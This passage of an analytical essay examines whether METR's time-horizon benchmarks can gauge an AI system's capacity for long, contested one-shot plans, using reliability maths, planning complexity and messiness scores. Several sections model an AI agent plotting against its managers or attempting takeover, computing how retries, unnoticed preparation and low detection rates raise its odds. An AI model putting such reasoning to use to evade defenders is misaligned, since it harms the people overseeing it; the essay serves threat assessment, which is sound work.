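METR's tasks do seem to be mixed in this way. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI models as an average task 4.7 times longer. An "80% horizon" could then mean the length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, or on one picked at random. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis put the first at 21 minutes and the second at under one minute, compared with METR's published 15.

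METR researchers disputed part of this in the comments, arguing that METR's own figure is closer to the random-task meaning. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. An evaluator needs the random-task meaning to assess an unfamiliar plan, and on this evidence that horizon is far more uncertain than the published intervals suggest.

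People's success rates fall more slowly than the agents' as tasks get longer. Hamilton's fits gave people a k of about 0.37, so a person with the same 16-hour horizon would have a 19% chance of completing a 167-hour task, about three times the agent's chance on the Weibull curve. An AI system with the same 50% horizon as people might therefore still do worse than them on long plans. However, the human figures are less reliable than the agents'. Kwa and colleagues thought many human failures came from a payment scheme that rewarded guessing or giving up early, and pooling people of different ability flattens the curve just as pooling tasks does.

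### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

METR estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. A simple calculation gives roughly the same number. An agent that fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 tasks in a row, so an agent must pass roughly 300 in a row before one can conclude, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time. The whole suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), across all lengths, has fewer than 300 tasks. Repeating those tasks would not make up the difference, because the suite would still lack other kinds of task that the agent might fail.

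The scoring would also have to be nearly perfect. If 2% of the tasks are broken or unfair, a flawless agent scores 98%, and every model's 99% horizon is measured as zero. Careless mistakes by the agents have a similar effect. In one alternative fit, METR capped the success rate at 99.5%, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. For the 16-hour system, that cap cuts the logistic 99% horizon from 4 minutes to under 2. With a cap below 99%, there would be no 99% horizon.

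METR reads its published 80% horizons off the same fitted curve that gives the 50% horizon, so they aren't separate measurements. The curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom can't be fitted separately. If an agent improves on tasks it used to pass one time in five, the fitted curve becomes shallower and the 80% horizon can drop, even though the agent does no worse on easier tasks.

The fitted curve may have understated the length of tasks Claude Opus 4.5 could complete reliably. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, the latter about the same as for older models. A logistic curve through those two points gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. That is hard to believe, since the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed practically all of METR's SWAA tasks,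 which take people up to 30 seconds. Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons came from METR's fitting mistake, which had lowered 80% horizons for all models. Even after correcting it, METR found that other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models.

### Twenty steps and a second chance

Suppose a one-shot plan has 20 irreversible steps, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If any failure ends the plan, its chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

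Now suppose a failed attempt leaves things as they were, as when a request goes unanswered, and the agent notices 80% of its failures in time to try once more. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and the plan with probability 0.988^20, or 79%. The whole improvement comes from recovery, since the agent's accuracy on each attempt is still 95%. For the plan to succeed 95% of the time, the agent would need 99.7% accuracy per attempt without recovery, but only 98.8% with it.

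An opponent can remove most of this benefit without being able to block any step for certain. Suppose the first failed attempt puts the opponent on guard, and the agent's success rate drops for every later attempt, including the retry:

| After the first failed attempt | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|
| Retry possible, nobody reacts | 79% |
| Opponent cuts the success rate of each later attempt to 80% | 55% |
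| Opponent cuts it to 50% | 39% |
| No retry possible | 36% |

The chance of success never falls below 36% because the agent makes no mistakes 36% of the time, which gives the opponent nothing to react to. An opponent who is already on guard when the plan starts would lower that figure too.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because tasks that did would have made human baselines more expensive. Their transcripts show how much newer models benefit from this. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place, tried several times to repair the file, introduced duplicated sections and indentation errors, and finally rewrote the whole file from scratch. It passed because its earlier errors had no effect once it had replaced the file.

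A horizon measured on such tasks includes the benefit of being able to retry. The agent in the example would score 79% on a benchmark that allows retries and 36% on an otherwise identical plan that doesn't. This is a more specific reason than METR's examples of vending machines and parties to treat benchmark success as an upper bound on success at an adversarial plan. The reason is incomplete because an agent that is good at noticing errors might also catch some before it acts, and that skill would carry over to a one-shot plan.

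### Small errors in long runs

The step calculation assumes that an agent is equally accurate at every step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that requires neither planning nor outside knowledge, so a model can fail only by making errors in carrying it out. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one or more of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

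In theory, small gains in accuracy compound over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs an error, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, even though the model could complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

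In practice, errors piled up faster than this. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but when they answered without reasoning first, even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of giving the correct total within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models handled long records better, but even those with over 200 billion parameters made more mistakes after seeing their own.

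This effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also made runs much longer. When models were asked to add up as many numbers as they could in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If accuracy was constant within the turn, GPT-5 got about 99.99% of steps right and Claude 4 Sonnet about 99.95%, so a difference of about 0.04 percentage points let GPT-5 complete a task five times as long.

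For older models, these results suggest a hazard rate that rises after the first error. Hamilton found the opposite in METR's data, though pooling easy and hard tasks could hide such a rise. Current agents reason before they act, so errors that lead to more errors are probably a smaller obstacle to long plans than they were in 2024. Compounding is more general, and it is a reason to be less confident that a system is safely incapable, because a barely visible gain per step can make a hopeless plan feasible. But Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary, not sufficient, for long real-world work. The task is to keep a running total, which has one correct value and one correct way to reach it, and nobody changes the numbers while the model is adding.

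### Bad luck or inability

An agent with a 60% success rate might pass the same 60% of tasks every time, or it might have a 60% chance of passing any task on each attempt. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced a score called pass^k that separates these cases by measuring the chance that an agent passes all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. With k equal to 8, the first agent scores 60% and the second scores 0.6^8, or 1.7%.

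A customer-service company cares about pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, because many customers ask for the same thing. A one-shot plan gets only one attempt, so pass^8 is not its chance of success. Repeated runs still matter here because they show whether an agent failed a task by chance or because it can't do it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring this directly by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that gets the same result every time it repeats a task scores 1, while one that succeeds on 60% of its attempts at every task scores 0.04. A high score doesn't imply high ability, since an agent that fails everything also scores 1.

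Consistency matters when the agent can choose its plan. If the first agent knows which tasks it can do, it can attempt only those and succeed nearly every time, so its 60% average badly understates the danger. The second agent gains nothing from choosing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* therefore also measures predictability, or how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The agents of early 2025 seem to have been weak at this. Kwa and colleagues observed that agents tended to assume they knew how to do a task and reconsidered only after failing. In one task, agents guessed how a software interface worked and opened the manual only when the guess produced an error. In a one-shot plan, an agent may learn of its mistake too late to fix it.

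Failures also differ in severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic, and proposes also measuring recoverability for systems that act on the outside world. Two agents that fail equally often could therefore have very different chances of completing a one-shot plan, depending on how many of their failures would ruin the plan.

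### When failure is cheap or goes unnoticed

An agent that can keep trying does not need to be reliable. The system with a one-hour horizon in the earlier example had a 2.4% chance of completing a 40-hour task. If its failures have no consequences and nobody notices them, 29 independent attempts give it a better-than-even chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give it a 91% chance. Many copies of the system can run at once, so this is a serious objection to the emphasis on 99% horizons.

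How far it goes depends on detection. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of exposing the agent and ending its chances for good. If it can otherwise try as often as it likes, its chance of eventual success is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 2.4%, that comes to 71% if the defenders catch one failure in a hundred, 20% if they catch one in ten, and 5% if they catch half. The agent's skill is the same in all three cases. A horizon doesn't measure d, which depends on the defenders as much as on the agent.

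The calculation also assumes the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon, and more attempts at those would probably have helped little. Of the two agents with a 60% average, the one that fails by chance passes any given task at least once in eight tries 99.9% of the time, while the other stays at 60%. Copies of one model presumably share most of its blind spots, so a thousand copies provide much less than a thousand independent chances. Defenders can also learn from the failures they notice, which raises d with each attempt.

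Even an agent with only one attempt need not wait for a 99% chance of success. A high threshold makes sense if the agent has a lot to lose from failure or expects better odds later, but an agent with little to lose might act on a 10% chance. The logistic curve gives the 16-hour system a 12% chance of completing a month-long task. If that task were a takeover, a 12% chance of success would be alarming, even though an employer would consider the system unreliable.

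A failed attempt is least likely to harm a plan during searching or preparation, when it may go unnoticed, and most likely to harm it at the steps that reveal the plan. Suppose 17 of the 20 steps in the earlier example can be repeated unnoticed until they work, and the other three must succeed the first time. The chance of success is then 0.95³, or 86%, and it would be the same if there were 170 repeatable steps.

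## What duration leaves out: depth, branching, hidden facts and commitment

The steps of the 20-step plan were fixed, whatever had happened before. In a hostile bid, what the bidder should do in the third week depends on how the board and the shareholders responded in the first two. Planning theory, the study of how to choose actions over time, describes such differences between tasks in terms that don't depend on how long the tasks take.

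Depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the result of the one before. Branching is the number of outcomes or replies a planner has to prepare for at each step. Commitment is the loss of options that comes from acting, and an irreversible step is the extreme case.

Two tasks can have the same duration and depth but differ in how much they branch. Suppose an accountant and a negotiator each have a task that takes a skilled person six hours. The accountant corrects six ledgers in order, because each one opens with the closing balance of the last. The negotiator holds six one-hour meetings, each about one clause of a contract, and the other side accepts the proposed clause, refuses it or offers its own. Later proposals should depend on earlier replies, so both tasks have a depth of six. The accountant has six ledgers to get right, while the negotiator might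 have to make a proposal in any of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 situations, and the talks can end in 3^6 = 729 ways.

METR's method partly accounts for depth, since it doesn't count many separate problems as one long task, but its formula has no term for branching.

Any one negotiation passes through only six of the 364 situations, so a negotiator who can think between meetings may never need to consider the rest. Many situations may also be equivalent. If only the numbers of acceptances, refusals and counter-offers matter, not their order, the 729 endings reduce to 28. Branching causes the most difficulty when it comes with commitment. An opening proposal that the negotiator can't withdraw has to suit every situation it might lead to, whereas the accountant can reopen the first ledger after finding a mistake in the fifth. The 20-step calculation assumed a 95% success rate per step, but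 features like these help determine that rate.

### Counting plans when facts are hidden

The standard model of planning under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in one of several states, the agent chooses an action, and the next state follows with a known probability. If the agent can see the state, a plan only has to name an action for each state at each step. With two states, two actions and five steps, there are 2^10 = 1,024 such plans. The planner can find the best one with ten comparisons between two actions, by choosing the best action in each state at the last step and then working backwards.

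In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent gets only an observation that hints at the state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, represent a plan for this case as a policy tree. The top of the tree gives the first action. One branch leads down from it for each possible observation, and at the end of each branch is the next action to take. Two histories that would lead to the same visible state may now call for different actions, so the tree needs a separate entry for each history. The number of possible trees is

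|A|^((|O|^T − 1)/(|O| − 1))

where |A| is the number of actions, |O| the number of observations and T the number of steps. The exponent is the number of entries in the tree. With two actions and two observations, the numbers are:

| Steps | Entries in the tree | Possible plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 |

Going from five steps to ten doubles the plan's duration if each step takes the same time, but the number of possible plans grows from about two billion to a number with 308 digits. The number grows even faster in problems with more possible actions and observations. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) covers games in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. In its patrolling problem, each agent has five actions, which gives it 5 possible plans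 for one step, 5^31 for two and 5^27,931, a number with 19,523 digits, for four.

An agent can avoid storing every history by keeping a belief state, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares whose third square is the goal. The other three look identical, and the agent starts on one of them without knowing which. A move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that would hit a wall stays where it is. If the agent moves east and doesn't see the goal, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares change from a third each to 10%, 45% and 45%. After another such move they are 10%, 16% and 74%. The agent is now fairly sure it is at the eastern end, although all the squares it has seen look the same.

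This works because the agent knows how often moves fail and what each square looks like. An opponent can change both. The board of a target company decides part of what the bidder sees, and a bidder that treats those signals as neutral evidence may become more confident but less accurate. The model's two-billion-plan problem is therefore a simplified version of the bidder's, since it assumes that the probabilities are known and that nobody chooses them.

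### What the complexity results prove

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. Problems in the class P can be solved in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows within the same kind of limit, but all known methods for the hardest of them can take time that grows exponentially. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in it, so a fast method for that problem would yield fast methods for all the others.

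In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best plan is P-complete when the agent can see the state, and PSPACE-complete when it can't and the number of steps is limited. Using many processors at once most likely can't speed up P-complete problems much, but it can speed up the same planning problems without chance. Extra copies of a planner may therefore be little help in planning a long chain of uncertain steps.

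Papadimitriou studied what he called games against nature, in which the opponent moves at random. Several natural problems of this kind are PSPACE-complete, and so are many games of limited length in which the opponent is trying to win and both players can see everything. Replacing a random opponent with a hostile one can make a particular plan far less likely to succeed without changing the problem's complexity class. Complexity classes are therefore a poor guide to how much difficulty a hostile opponent adds.

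Difficulty rises even more when several agents share a goal but can't share what they see. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that with two or more such agents the problem is NEXP-complete, which means it provably has no polynomial-time method. PSPACE-complete problems are only widely believed to lack one. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the difference as roughly that between exponential and doubly exponential difficulty.

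The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two squares at random from an enormous grid and reveals one to each agent. Each agent chooses a tile for its own square without knowing the other's square or choice. They avoid a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one valid pattern. If the squares are neighbours, for example, the tiles must match. To be certain of avoiding the penalty, the agents must agree beforehand on a valid pattern for the whole grid. A 1,024 by 1,024 grid has more than a million squares, but the agents choose after only 40 steps, because each step reveals one binary digit of a position. Each agent then makes a single real decision. Counting steps or decisions would badly underestimate how much the agents have to work out in advance.

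Bernstein and colleagues study agents that cooperate, so their result doesn't directly address opponents, but it is relevant to a plan that many copies of an AI system carry out together. If the copies can freely share all their observations, they face only the single-agent problem. An opponent who makes communication unreliable or risky could return them to the harder multi-agent problem without blocking any step of the plan.

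### What they leave open

All these theorems are about finding the best plan for the hardest problems in a class. An agent needs only a plan that works often enough for the problem it has. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that every policy tree could in principle be the best one for some belief state, but that this seems rare in practice. Most trees are never better than the alternatives, so a planner can discard them.

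Plans that people can use also tend to be short enough to write down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that considering only plans with a compact description moves the partially observed problem from PSPACE-complete to a class that researchers believe is easier, though it still has no known fast method.

The complexity classes also depend on how a problem is described. When the planner can see the state, planning is easy relative to the length of a list of every possible state, but no one could write that list for a company or a large codebase. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that if the description lists facts and actions instead of all the states, planning is PSPACE-complete even when the result of every action is certain. By that standard, a programming task with no opponent can be as hard in the worst case as a game against nature. Complexity theory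 therefore doesn't neatly separate METR's tasks from contested plans.

The theorems also apply to human planners, who run companies and election campaigns without finding optimal policies. They therefore give no reason to expect an AI system to fail where people succeed, and the people defending against a plan face the same limits. The theorems do show that two problems with the same number of steps can differ enormously in how much planning they require, so neither the number of steps nor the time it takes to carry them out is a general measure of difficulty.

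### When waiting beats acting

Economists separately worked out what a planner loses by committing. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can develop land now or later but can't restore it afterward, and who learns more about the land's value over time.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to dam a valley. Building now yields a net benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, the dam will be worth either 60 more or 40 less than the untouched valley, with equal probability, and a survey will have shown which by then. Building now is worth 10 + ½ × 60 − ½ × 40 = 20 on average. If the government waits, it gets nothing in the first period, but it builds in the second only if the survey is favourable, so waiting is worth ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30 on average. Although building now is profitable on average,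 waiting is better, even for a government that doesn't mind risk.

A planner who forgets that the survey is coming makes the opposite choice. On average the dam is worth 10 in the second period, so this planner compares 10 for waiting with 20 for building, and builds. The value of waiting is 30 for someone who will use the survey and 10 for someone who won't, and the difference of 20 is the option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula

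E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

where B₀ and B₁ are the second-period benefits without and with the dam, and E is the average over what the survey might show. The result is never negative. It is zero if the planner learns nothing by waiting or can't postpone the decision. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, had simply used the averages.

An opponent reduces the value of waiting. Suppose the campaigners have a probability c of getting the valley protected before the second period. Waiting is then worth 30 × (1 − c), which is less than 20 once c exceeds one third. The government has to judge how quickly the campaigners can act as well as what the survey might find, and the campaigners have good reason to hide their progress.

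If the government could remove the dam at no cost, it would do best to build immediately. It would collect 10 in the first period and keep the dam only after a favourable survey, for a total of 40. Most benchmark tasks also allow actions to be undone and so reward acting early, which is the wrong habit when a step is irreversible and more information is coming.

METR's tasks contain one common irreversible step, submitting the answer. In the sample of failed runs that Kwa and colleagues classified, o1 abandoned the task prematurely in 16 of 32, either submitting nonsense or submitting an answer without checking it. GPT-4 did so in 8 of 31. They caution that o1's failures were on harder tasks, and both models are old. Still, deciding to check an answer before submitting it takes a person seconds and adds almost nothing to a task's measured length, yet half of o1's failures in the sample involved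 getting that decision wrong.

### Does human time already include this?

A strong defence of task horizons is that they already reflect branching, hidden facts and irreversible choices, because these slow people down too. A negotiation with 364 possible situations might need three working days of preparation before its six hours of meetings. It would then take a person about 30 hours, and adding a penalty for branching would count the same difficulty twice.

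METR's data give this some support. The time people need for a task predicts the models' average success rate well, and the tasks METR rated as messiest, meaning most like untidy real work, also tend to take people longest. The suite has very few short, messy tasks.

The reply works best when people can keep trying until they succeed. Suppose each attempt at a puzzle takes an hour and has a 20% chance of success. If people can retry, they need five attempts on average, and the task counts as several hours long. If they get only one attempt, 80% fail, and METR would record the task as one hour long because it times only successful attempts. When retries are impossible, difficulty leads to more failures instead of longer times. Kwa and colleagues accept that their ratings of the longest tasks are probably too low for this reason.

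Hidden facts can make a task harder for models than its length suggests, even when the human time used to measure that length could already reflect them. Kwa and colleagues found that two tasks, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", were among the hardest for models relative to other tasks of similar length. Both ask for the formula of a hidden function, and each test of the function carries a penalty. Of the tasks in the suite, these come closest to gathering information under commitment. Two tasks are weak evidence, though, and function-guessing may be unusual in other ways.

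A change that makes a task take people longer can also make it easier for a model. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task about finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and stopped telling the solver which report to look in. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", failed to find it because the document was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more broadly.

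Speed probably makes some of these features easier for machines than for people. A program can examine all 364 of the negotiator's situations before the first meeting, while a person would need days. Human time may therefore overstate how difficult branching is for a machine when the rules and possible replies are known. But speed doesn't help a program learn hidden facts that only the other side's reply will reveal. An evaluator who applies one penalty for "complexity" to every contested plan would miss this difference.

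### What the models find hard together

One of METR's robustness checks offers a more general test of whether human time absorbs everything. For each model and task, Kwa and colleagues calculated the excess success rate

(observed success − predicted success) / predicted success

where the prediction uses only the task's length and the model's horizon. A model that passes 60% of its attempts when its curve predicts 40% has an excess of 0.5. If length were the only thing that made tasks easy or hard for models in general, and METR had measured it perfectly, then knowing where one model beat its prediction would say nothing about where another did. The correlation between models would be about zero.

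The average correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.71 for raw success rates. Length therefore accounts for much of what models have in common, but far from all of it. The same tasks tend to be harder than their length predicts across models. If each model's excess consists of a part that all models share and an independent part of its own, the shared part accounts for about 38% of the variation.

This counts against the claim that human time accounts for all the difficulty, but it doesn't identify what else matters. Some of the correlation may come from errors in the human times. If METR lists a two-hour task as four hours long, every model will seem to do surprisingly well on it. The curve could also have the wrong shape, since Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between tasks shorter and longer than a minute. Models' results would then differ from their predictions in the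 same direction at the same task lengths. The models' training data also overlaps, so they may all find a task easy because its solution is public. Branching, hidden facts and commitment are other possible explanations.

Separating duration from these other properties would require tasks that take people equally long but differ in, say, how many replies the solver must prepare for. METR didn't build its suite for that, and even a correlation of zero would have shown only that human time works well among tasks that mostly lack an opponent and irreversible steps.

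## Experiments with messier and less familiar work

METR could not vary one property at a time, but it tested whether the tidiness of its tasks affected the results. It rated the tasks on features of messy real work, repeated the measurement on other benchmarks, and had agents attempt repairs to its own software. Kwa and colleagues found little sign of slower progress on the somewhat more realistic tasks, but they did not rule out slower progress across the full range of software engineering work.

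They also name five systematic differences between the suite and real tasks. The right-hand column applies each one to the hostile bid from earlier:

| Difference | METR's tasks | A hostile bid |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A program scores every task, which limits the form of a solution and the need for value judgments | Shareholders, courts and the bidder's own board disagree about what counts as success |
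| Other agents | None of the tasks involves another autonomous agent | The target's board and rival bidders respond |
| Resources | Few tasks require careful use of anything scarce | Money, time and goodwill run out |
| Mistakes | Very few tasks punish a single error | One leaked letter can end the bid |
| Environment | Nothing much changes unless the agent changes it | Share prices and interest rates move every day |

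Lee adds that at work it is often unclear what needs doing, that goals change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. METR's January post notes that no task in the suite involves an exchange of several turns with a person. It is therefore unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that a system can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who gets none. A system plotting against its managers would get no such feedback.

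According to the same post, METR's staff, like most benchmark makers, mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. Work that seems further out of reach is less likely to enter the suite, however common it is in the world.

### Sixteen kinds of mess

To find out whether such differences affect performance, Kwa and colleagues checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 features and gave a task one point for each. The total is its messiness score. Four of the features bear directly on opposed plans:

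- Exploited suboptimal behaviour: something in the task, such as a competitor, takes advantage of weak moves.
- Irreversible mistakes: the agent could plausibly make an error that it cannot undo and that rules out full success.
- Dynamic environment: the surroundings change in ways that matter even if the agent does nothing.
- Information seeking: the agent has to go and find facts that nobody has handed to it.

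The other twelve are that the task comes from real life, resources are limited, the environment is hard to reset, it is difficult to tell what another action would have led to, scoring is not purely automatic, the instructions don't spell out the scoring rules, the solution must meet an unstated requirement to work more generally, no way to check progress is supplied, the task requires real-time coordination, the agent must modify itself, the agent must improve its own abilities, and the situation is novel.

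The average task scored 3.2 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A hostile bid has all four of the listed features and most of the rest, so it would probably score at least 12. Among tasks of similar length, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower.

METR chose the features partly because it had seen models struggle with them, so some penalty was likely from the start. If researchers watch an agent fail ten tasks, write down what those tasks have in common, and then rate the same tasks for that feature, the agent will do worse on the tasks rated higher even if the shared feature is a coincidence. The list also reflects the weaknesses of models from early 2025. A feature that is rare in the suite, such as an opponent, had little chance to cause noticeable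 failures.

The score weights all 16 features equally. A task with a competitor, irreversible mistakes, a changing environment and hidden facts gets four points, and so does a task that comes from real life, is unfamiliar, has no supplied checks and has vague scoring rules. The average penalty is the same for both, although the first is much closer to an adversarial plan.

### Why the slope cannot reach a score of 15

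Suppose a model passes half of all tasks of some length at the average messiness score of 3.2. A task of the same length that scores 15 is 11.8 points higher. At 8.1 percentage points per point, the straight line lowers the success rate by about 96 percentage points, which puts it at −46%. The line reaches zero at a score of about 9.4, near the bottom of the range for a research paper.

Since a success rate can't be negative, the line has to bend somewhere, and METR has no tasks above 8 to show where or how. Other rules give the same drop for the first added point, from 50% to 41.9%, and then separate:

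| Effect of each added point | Success at a score of 8 | Success at a score of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 8.1 percentage points | 11% | −46% |
| Lose 16.2% of whatever success rate remains | 21% | 6% |
| Multiply the odds of success by 0.72 | 17% | 2% |

At a score of 8, the three rules give results within ten points of each other, a difference that a small sample of very messy tasks could easily hide. At 15, one rule gives an impossible result and the other two differ by a factor of three, with no particular reason to prefer either. The penalty might level off if an agent that can handle five kinds of mess can also handle ten. It might also grow, because an opponent waiting for a mistake makes an irreversible one more damaging.

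Under the odds rule, each point multiplies the odds of success by 0.72, which on METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1 has the same effect as making the task 39% longer. Over 11.8 points, this compounds to a factor of 47, which would reduce a 16-hour horizon to 20 minutes. The tenfold penalty for opposition in the earlier example would correspond to about seven points. These conversions show how much the result depends on the choice of rule, but they don't estimate the difficulty of any real plan.

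No model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks that take people at least a minute, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its headline result. His argument is based on METR's original preprint of March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about an hour.

Witkin's 30% figure combines the effects of messiness and length, because it is a raw success rate and the messy tasks in the suite also tend to be long. The curve with a slope of 1 predicts that a model with a one-hour horizon will pass 30% of tasks that take people 2 hours 20 minutes, even with no penalty for messiness. It predicts 84% at that length for a model with a 12-hour horizon. Witkin makes a good case that the messier tasks are the better guide to a software engineer's job, but his figure describes models that newer ones have long since overtaken.

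### What a steady trend would mean

Success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. Kwa and colleagues looked for a plateau on the messier tasks and found no evidence of one. These results are the best experimental support for the view that messiness lowers a system's performance without slowing its improvement.

If that view held everywhere, messiness would only delay when models can do a task. Suppose it makes a task as hard as a tidy task three times longer. With horizons doubling every four months, a model that can do the messy task would arrive about six months after one that can do the tidy version. Even the 47-fold penalty would mean a delay of only 22 months. If trends stayed steady, the low scores on messy tasks that people sometimes cite as reassurance about dangerous plans would mean only that the danger comes later.

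Very little evidence supports extending the trend to plans that face opposition, though. METR compared tasks that have few of the 16 features with tasks that have more of them, and no task had more than eight. The 2025 suite contained five tasks about writing code that withstands an adversary, among roughly a hundred tasks longer than a minute. If all five had been in the messier half and models had made no progress on them, the average improvement in that half would have been only about a tenth smaller, a difference nobody would have noticed in data this noisy.

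A trend for plans that face opponents would also have to specify the opponent and the year, because opponents can improve. A benchmark task written in 2024 is just as hard in 2026, so any improvement in the models appears as a higher success rate. But a company's board can hire better advisers or use the same AI system as the bidder. If both sides improve equally, the bidder's chance of success may not change, even though the bidder could now easily beat the board of two years earlier.

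Results from the two halves of METR's suite provide some evidence about messy software work but very little about plans that opponents are trying to defeat. They don't show whether progress on such plans is slower, because they would look much the same either way.

### Unfamiliar code and different clocks

The repairs to METR's own software are the closest of these checks to ordinary work. The agents' results matched the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'. METR describes the set of repairs as uncontaminated, meaning that models had not seen the solutions in training. Because the set was small, the result is modest evidence that horizons carry over from purpose-built tasks to a real codebase.

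The 5- to 18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, an agent would need 9 to 17 months to reach the same horizon on the maintainers' scale that it now has on the contractors' scale. An outside attacker starts in the contractors' position. An AI agent that already works inside a company may fall between the contractors and the maintainers, because it can read internal documents and code that an outsider would first have to find.

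The method used to time human work can distort the trend in horizons as well as their level. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The SWE-bench times are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to learn the code. Kwa and colleagues found that these estimates were furthest below their contractors' actual times on the easiest tasks, which makes weak models look weaker and growth look faster.

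As an invented example, suppose the estimators put an easy task at 5 minutes and a hard one at an hour, while contractors need 20 minutes and an hour. One model can just manage the easy task, and a model released 250 days later can just manage the hard one. The horizon has then grown twelvefold by the estimators' times, doubling every 70 days, but only threefold by the contractors' times, doubling every 158 days, even though the models and their successes are the same. The faster trend on SWE-bench is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks, although it still supports exponential growth.

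Unfamiliarity doesn't always hurt a model. In the file-search experiment described earlier, the messier version took people longer but was easier for o1. An evaluator who only counted messy features would have expected it to be harder for o1. One task is not enough to show how often this happens, but it is a reason to test whether a feature makes a task harder instead of assuming that it does.

### Horizons outside software

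In 2025 METR applied the same method to benchmarks from other fields. In METR's January post, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use, in which an agent operates programs by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of one to three minutes for visual computer use. According to the post, poor perception partly explains the difference. The post also lists a horizon of about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on making coffee in the real world.

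Length and mess explain little of this. Clicking through a form is short, tidy and easy to check, but models found it hard because their vision was poor. A plan that spans several fields can therefore fail because of one small part. Suppose a plan takes people ten hours, nine of them programming and one operating unfamiliar programs by sight. An agent has a ten-hour horizon for programming and a ten-minute horizon for the visual work. With a constant hazard rate in each field, it has a 54% chance of completing the programming and a 1.6% chance of completing the visual work, or 0.8% for the whole plan. If all ten hours had been programming, its chance would have been 50%.

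An evaluator could use that result to rule out the plan only if the agent can't avoid the hour of visual work. The agent might control the same programs through text commands or pay a person to do the clicking. A weakness in one field protects the defenders only while every workable plan depends on that field, and a better vision model could remove the weakness without any change in the agent's ability to plan.

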